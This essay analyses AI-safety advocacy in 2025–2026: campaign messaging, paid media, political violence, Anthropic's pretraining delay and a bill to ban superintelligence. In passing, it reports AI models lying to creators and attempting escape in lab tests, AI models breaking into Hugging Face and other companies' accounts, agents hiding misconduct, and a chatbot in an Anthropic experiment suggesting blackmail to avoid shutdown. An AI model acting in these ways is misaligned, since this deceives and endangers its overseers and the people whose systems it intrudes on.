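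*Preparing for a warning shot* gives accidents a larger role. Governments rarely regulate a danger that has only been forecast, but after an incident advocates can ask for a response to something that has happened. Only then may a pause become open to discussion. Sanders's bill fits this account, although only one senator has announced it and it is far from becoming law.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, believes that people can come to take AI risk seriously without a disaster. He has watched concern grow for more than 15 years, and especially fast since the start of 2026. He thinks the main obstacle is that people are not paying attention, which public statements, lost jobs or a harmless incident could change. He also thinks politicians will treat AI differently from most dangers once they realise it could kill them too. A disaster that gave everyone time to learn might never come, so waiting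 for one would be foolish.

Krueger compares AI with nuclear weapons, which governments understood to be enormously destructive before anyone had exploded one. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because that understanding led the United States to build the bomb. After the war, it and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament but could not agree on terms. Their first treaty to limit nuclear tests came in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war. Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, so the crisis probably helped complete an agreement already under discussion.

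Others expect people to get used to AI accidents. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, people used to assume that the world would take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models had done both in laboratory tests by 2025, and the response was a "collective shrug". Each new attempt is only slightly more competent than the last, so it is no longer news.

The attack on Hugging Face is a partial counterexample, because it led to a Senate investigation, which years of laboratory results had not done. The next similar event will be a better test. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also entered a few accounts on other companies' services, and it expects such incidents to become more common. If newspapers and legislators give the tenth break-in much less attention than the first, even when it does more damage, people will have grown used to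 them. A further difficulty, which Senator Andy Kim raised at the September hearing according to Liu, is that companies may never make many of these incidents public.

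## What campaigners should say first, and what fear costs them

Campaigners can't choose when an accident happens, so they have to decide what to tell people in the meantime. Some say openly that AI could kill everyone. Others start with jobs, children or data centres and hope to bring up extinction later. For years, most of the money went to quietly persuading officials, researchers and company staff, without involving the public.

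A campaigner can combine these approaches, because choosing a message is different from choosing an audience. ControlAI, a British non-profit, gives members of parliament and YouTube viewers the same blunt warning.

### Saying it plainly

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues for bluntness. He thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone encourages others to treat the belief as shameful. He recalls urging guests at a dinner to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest guest said that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official answered that superintelligence might wipe everyone out and the process could start within three years.

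Soares also cites the people who read his and Yudkowsky's book before publication. The two men approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. Soares admits that his evidence is partly filtered. Few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would yet endorse it publicly. This is a problem for his argument because members of Congress have to vote for a law in public.

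Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares had advised the drafters to mention extinction and demand tougher rules. He thought politicians had mistaken the bill for an attempt to protect established companies, because people who expected everyone to die would demand more than annual safety reports. He accepts that the veto fits both explanations. The friend was later surprised by how many prominent people endorsed the book, but pointed out that bluntness could work in 2025 and still have been the wrong approach in 2023.

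ControlAI has the best record of using the plain warning on politicians. With a staff of three, it persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from different parties to publicly support AI safety measures. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* credits it with two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment to a government bill in March 2026. The assessment compares its recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns, including Greenpeace's Climate Vote, and recommends further funding of ControlAI to anyone who takes extinction from AI seriously. But signing a statement is easy for a politician, and a campaign can recruit quickly without changing the law.

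### Starting closer to home

The Seismic Foundation found that the public worries less about extinction than about lost jobs and damage to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A British trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026 measured people's readiness to act. Environmental damage scored 100, lost jobs 58 and extinction 14.

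Supporters of starting with nearer harms also have a political argument. Lobbyists are most powerful when an issue is technical and few voters are watching. Once voters care enough about an issue to change their vote, a politician has less use for a company's donations. Local opposition to data centres stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and campaigners would like some of that effort to go toward rules for the most capable models.

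They point to Britain's Online Safety Act as a law that expanded. The death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, helped build support for it. The government has since extended the act to AI chatbots, and Parliament rejected a call to repeal it after more than half a million people signed a petition. The act shows that a law prompted by one harm can later cover another, even if its original supporters never think about the second. But so far the additions have mostly concerned harm to people who use online services or appear in pictures on them, which is a very different problem from controlling a superintelligence.

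### Whether supporters move on to extinction

This strategy is weakest at moving people from concern about the nearer harm to concern about extinction. An organiser at PauseAI gave the strategy up after struggling with this problem for about a year. The organiser had expected people who joined for any reason to come to care about extinction eventually, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. PauseAI got the organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with about 80,000 members, to share its material, but nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The organiser now wants extinction to be at the centre of everything PauseAI does.

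The comparison with veganism may explain part of the failure. Someone who has given up meat for the environment can accept the moral argument without changing their diet again. PauseAI, by contrast, was asking artists to support a remedy for a different problem from their own. A pause in building more powerful models would do nothing about the image generators already on sale, and an illustrator who wants payment for copied work could be satisfied with a licensing law.

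One organiser's experience is limited evidence, since few people respond to any message in a large Facebook group. PauseAI did not report sending the same artists a message about extinction for comparison. People who join a campaign over chatbots and children might also be easier to persuade, because they may wonder what else a company can't control if it can't control what its product tells a child.

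The evidence on the other side is thin too. Engagious's dial tests led people from familiar harms to possible disasters in a single session, but nobody checked what they thought a month later. Senator Bernie Sanders already combined the two concerns when he proposed a halt to new data centres in March 2026, so his proposal in September to ban superintelligence is not evidence of a conversion. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from his office, presented the March bill as a way to protect "the safety of humanity", and *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) put experts' warnings of catastrophe first among the bill's findings.

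An alliance may achieve something even if nobody changes their mind. A farmer who blocks a data centre to protect the local water supply also makes it a little harder to train large models, whatever the farmer thinks of superintelligence. But if the company offers to pay for a new reservoir, the farmer can accept, and an ally who fears extinction will have gained only some delay. A campaign group could find out how often its members' main worry changes by asking them every year which danger worries them most, and comparing those who joined over jobs with those who joined over extinction.

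### Whether it is honest to lead with another concern

Soares's complaint that indirect messages seem "fishy" is mainly about whether they work, but a message could work and still be dishonest. A campaigner who worries about both unemployment and extinction isn't lying by mentioning unemployment first. But suppose Tom, who cares only about extinction, hands out a leaflet asking illustrators to donate to a campaign for artists' rights, then spends the money lobbying for a halt to superintelligence. Every sentence in the leaflet may be true, but the illustrators have good reason to feel cheated, because they would have acted differently if they had known his purpose.

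Tom could avoid this by saying in the leaflet that his group's main worry is extinction and that it also wants artists to be paid. PauseAI did something similar when it protested against Google DeepMind for breaking safety commitments made at an international summit in Seoul. The organiser doubted that keeping those commitments would decide humanity's fate, but thought breaking them was wrong in itself. The protesters still gave extinction as a major reason to care in their signs, speeches and even a comic sketch.

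Honesty also limits what the coalition can do later. If Tom's group drops the subject as soon as the illustrators get their licensing law, the illustrators will conclude that he was using them, and they may warn the next group he approaches.

### Persuading insiders

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The money helped train people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. This approach is attractive because a few thousand people make most of the important decisions about AI, and many of them can follow a technical argument. It also avoids turning the subject into a party dispute before anyone has agreed on a policy.

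*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* argued in early 2025 that more papers and private meetings would persuade almost nobody, because researchers had made up their minds and the Trump administration associated AI safety with "wokeness". It said the general public, by contrast, had barely heard the argument about existential risk. One reply objected that machine-learning researchers revise their views all the time as new evidence appears.

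Later events at least partly supported the reply. In April 2026, an Anthropic model's hacking abilities alarmed American security officials, which showed that technical evidence could still change some minds that had seemed closed a year earlier.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, raised a different objection. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. A researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason not to call for its closure. But insiders can also be the witnesses the public finds most credible. Jacob Coxon's warning in September drew so much attention because he had just left Anthropic. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about such dangers, replied to *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* that the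 group's own research found that the most persuasive messenger was a leading AI professor on a trusted channel.

### Paying for an audience

In 2025 and 2026, several groups turned from elite institutions to mass media. ControlAI's own YouTube videos received just over 8,000 views in those two years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One video it paid another creator to make received 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science programme SciShow received 1.8 million.

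Other groups have spent money in the same way. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to produce material about AI safety and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators and required that 60% of what they made during it be about AI's effects on society. One of them, Janet Oganah, discusses AI mainly in terms of jobs. Her audience is about 70% women and includes many people in Africa and the African diaspora.

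View counts measure how many people started a video, but they are little evidence of what those people believed afterwards. Hank Green, the star of the sponsored SciShow episode, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, and viewers could easily have agreed with him. In mid-2025 Soares saw a real chance that politicians, journalists and "your neighbor" would be taking extinction seriously by the end of the year. YouGov's measure of American concern hardly changed between June 2025 and the following spring, so the early videos had at most a small effect on ordinary Americans.

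The competition for views also rewards exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had little success with one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, using a detail from Anthropic's research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Someone who saw only the title would not learn that the events took place in an experiment.

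### Despair, failed forecasts and party labels

Frightening people can exhaust a campaign's existing supporters. The PauseAI organiser was answering a young biomedicine graduate who had followed the subject since the 2023 open letter. The graduate described repeated bouts of severe depression and anxiety, and thought that constant warnings and protests left people either overwhelmed or dismissive. When someone else suggested joining PauseAI or ControlAI to do useful work, the graduate replied that this missed the point, because years of unsuccessful protests had taught people to expect failure. We can't tell from one person's account how common such despair is, but a campaign that wants volunteers for a decade has reason to find out.

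Dated predictions also put campaigners' credibility at risk. A forecast that AI will kill everyone by 2030 can only damage it, because nobody would be alive to see the forecast come true. Even someone who gives only a 10% chance of extinction within ten years has this problem, because listeners may remember the date and forget the 10%. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* cites research suggesting that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject and are hearing the case for the first time. If so, a failed prediction could make the same audience harder to persuade later.

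Advocates can protect themselves by making smaller predictions that people can check. Those who said that capable agents would try to hide their misconduct could point to the attack on Hugging Face. A forecast about what models will do next year still risks some embarrassment, but it can earn trust.

Party division may be the most serious of these harms, because a halt lasting decades would have to survive many changes of government. Worry about extinction has grown among American liberals since 2023 but not among conservatives. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump call AI safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of wanting rules that would favour Anthropic. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides has polarised the field. She said policymakers now tend to either embrace AI safety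 or push back against it, while civil rights need more attention.

Advocates have tried to keep the partisan split from becoming entrenched. The Future of Life Institute got Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right, and Sanders and Ralph Nader on the left, to sign a declaration that humans should stay in charge of AI. Before the midterm elections, the group Public First Action announced $15 million to support Republicans who favour guardrails. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* names four of them, including Josh Hawley, who was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Opponents can easily reply that some of the money came from an AI company, since Anthropic had given the group $20 million.

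### The attacks of spring 2026

In spring 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that someone using the suspect's name had written on Substack about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *AI populism's warning shots*, a commentary published within days, adds that the suspect, aged 20, had joined a PauseAI chat group and written about existential risk, accusing AI executives of "gambling with your future". The commentary also reports that two other people, aged 23 and 25, fired at Altman's door later that weekend. Nobody was hurt in either attack. The commentary gives no motive for the shooting, so it should not count as violence motivated by fear of extinction.

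According to the same commentary, most prominent people in AI safety condemned the violence, including some of Altman's harshest critics. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, blamed the inflammatory language of "doomers" for the Molotov attack. OpenAI has a political interest in discrediting them, but advocates can't simply dismiss the charge, given the suspect's reported writings. Those writings also expressed anger at the executives personally, and nobody can tell from a few posts how much each motive mattered.

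Millions of people have heard that AI may kill everyone and have attacked nobody, but a single listener who turns violent could kill someone. If a listener believes that a particular executive is about to kill their children, violence can start to look like self-defence. Advocates therefore have a practical as well as a moral reason to explain that other companies would keep developing AI without Altman and that only binding rules could stop them all.

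In Indiana, around the same time, the local councillor Ron Gibson woke to 13 gunshots and found a note on his doorstep that read "NO DATA CENTERS". He had recently approved a data centre that he said would create 300 jobs over three years. The note did not mention extinction. The shooting is a warning to campaigners who want to start with nearer harms, because they hope to use local anger. In the Social Change Lab's trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted whether people would act.

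### What the companies announced on 30 November

By November, voters had been telling pollsters for months that AI was moving too fast. On November 30, Anthropic and OpenAI both published plans for restraint. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive presented his plan as a follow-up to his September call for a slowdown.

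In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to his explanation, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it went ahead, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

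That explanation does not mention public opinion. The omission proves little, because companies seldom admit to giving in to pressure, but other causes are also plausible. Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown from more than a thousand technology workers put pressure on Anthropic from inside the industry. A company that depends on a few hundred exceptional researchers may worry more about losing them than about a bad poll. Anthropic may also have wanted to look responsible before a new Congress started writing laws.

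The delay was also much smaller than many worried people wanted. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's plan a step in the right direction. But Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

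OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities, and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say the aim is to preserve individual freedom and humanity's control over its future, and they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The stated aim is close to what many frightened voters say they want, and Altman and Brockman may have chosen the words with those voters in mind. However, a limit that depends on other companies' agreement doesn't restrict OpenAI until they agree. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of a change in behaviour, because it gave competitors six weeks.

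### The bill to ban superintelligence

Elected politicians have a more direct reason than companies to respond to public fear. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, justified the bill by saying that there was a "frightening new story" about the technology companies nearly every day. Sanders and Casar announced the bill several days before Coxon resigned, so the alarm that followed Coxon's warning can't have caused the announcement.

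Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence broadly. Their ban would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, as well as any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also:

- pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules
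- require the department's approval before a company released an advanced system
- punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with a "corporate death penalty"
- direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence

Because the bill's definition is broad, a court might have to decide whether the ban applied to products that millions of people were using. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that Brockman said might already count as artificial general intelligence.

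Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. One, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Some campaigners thought the bill went too far. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The same week, Trump said that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

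The bill had no number when its sponsors published it on 23 September, and it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It had made no reported progress by early December. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January, Sanders and Casar will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses, but many of them have never supported a ban, and Trump could veto one.

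Public concern had a clearer effect on possible presidential candidates for 2028, who Fortune reports rushed out proposals in September to show that they were taking AI seriously. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. In California, Newsom ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, two years after he vetoed SB 1047.
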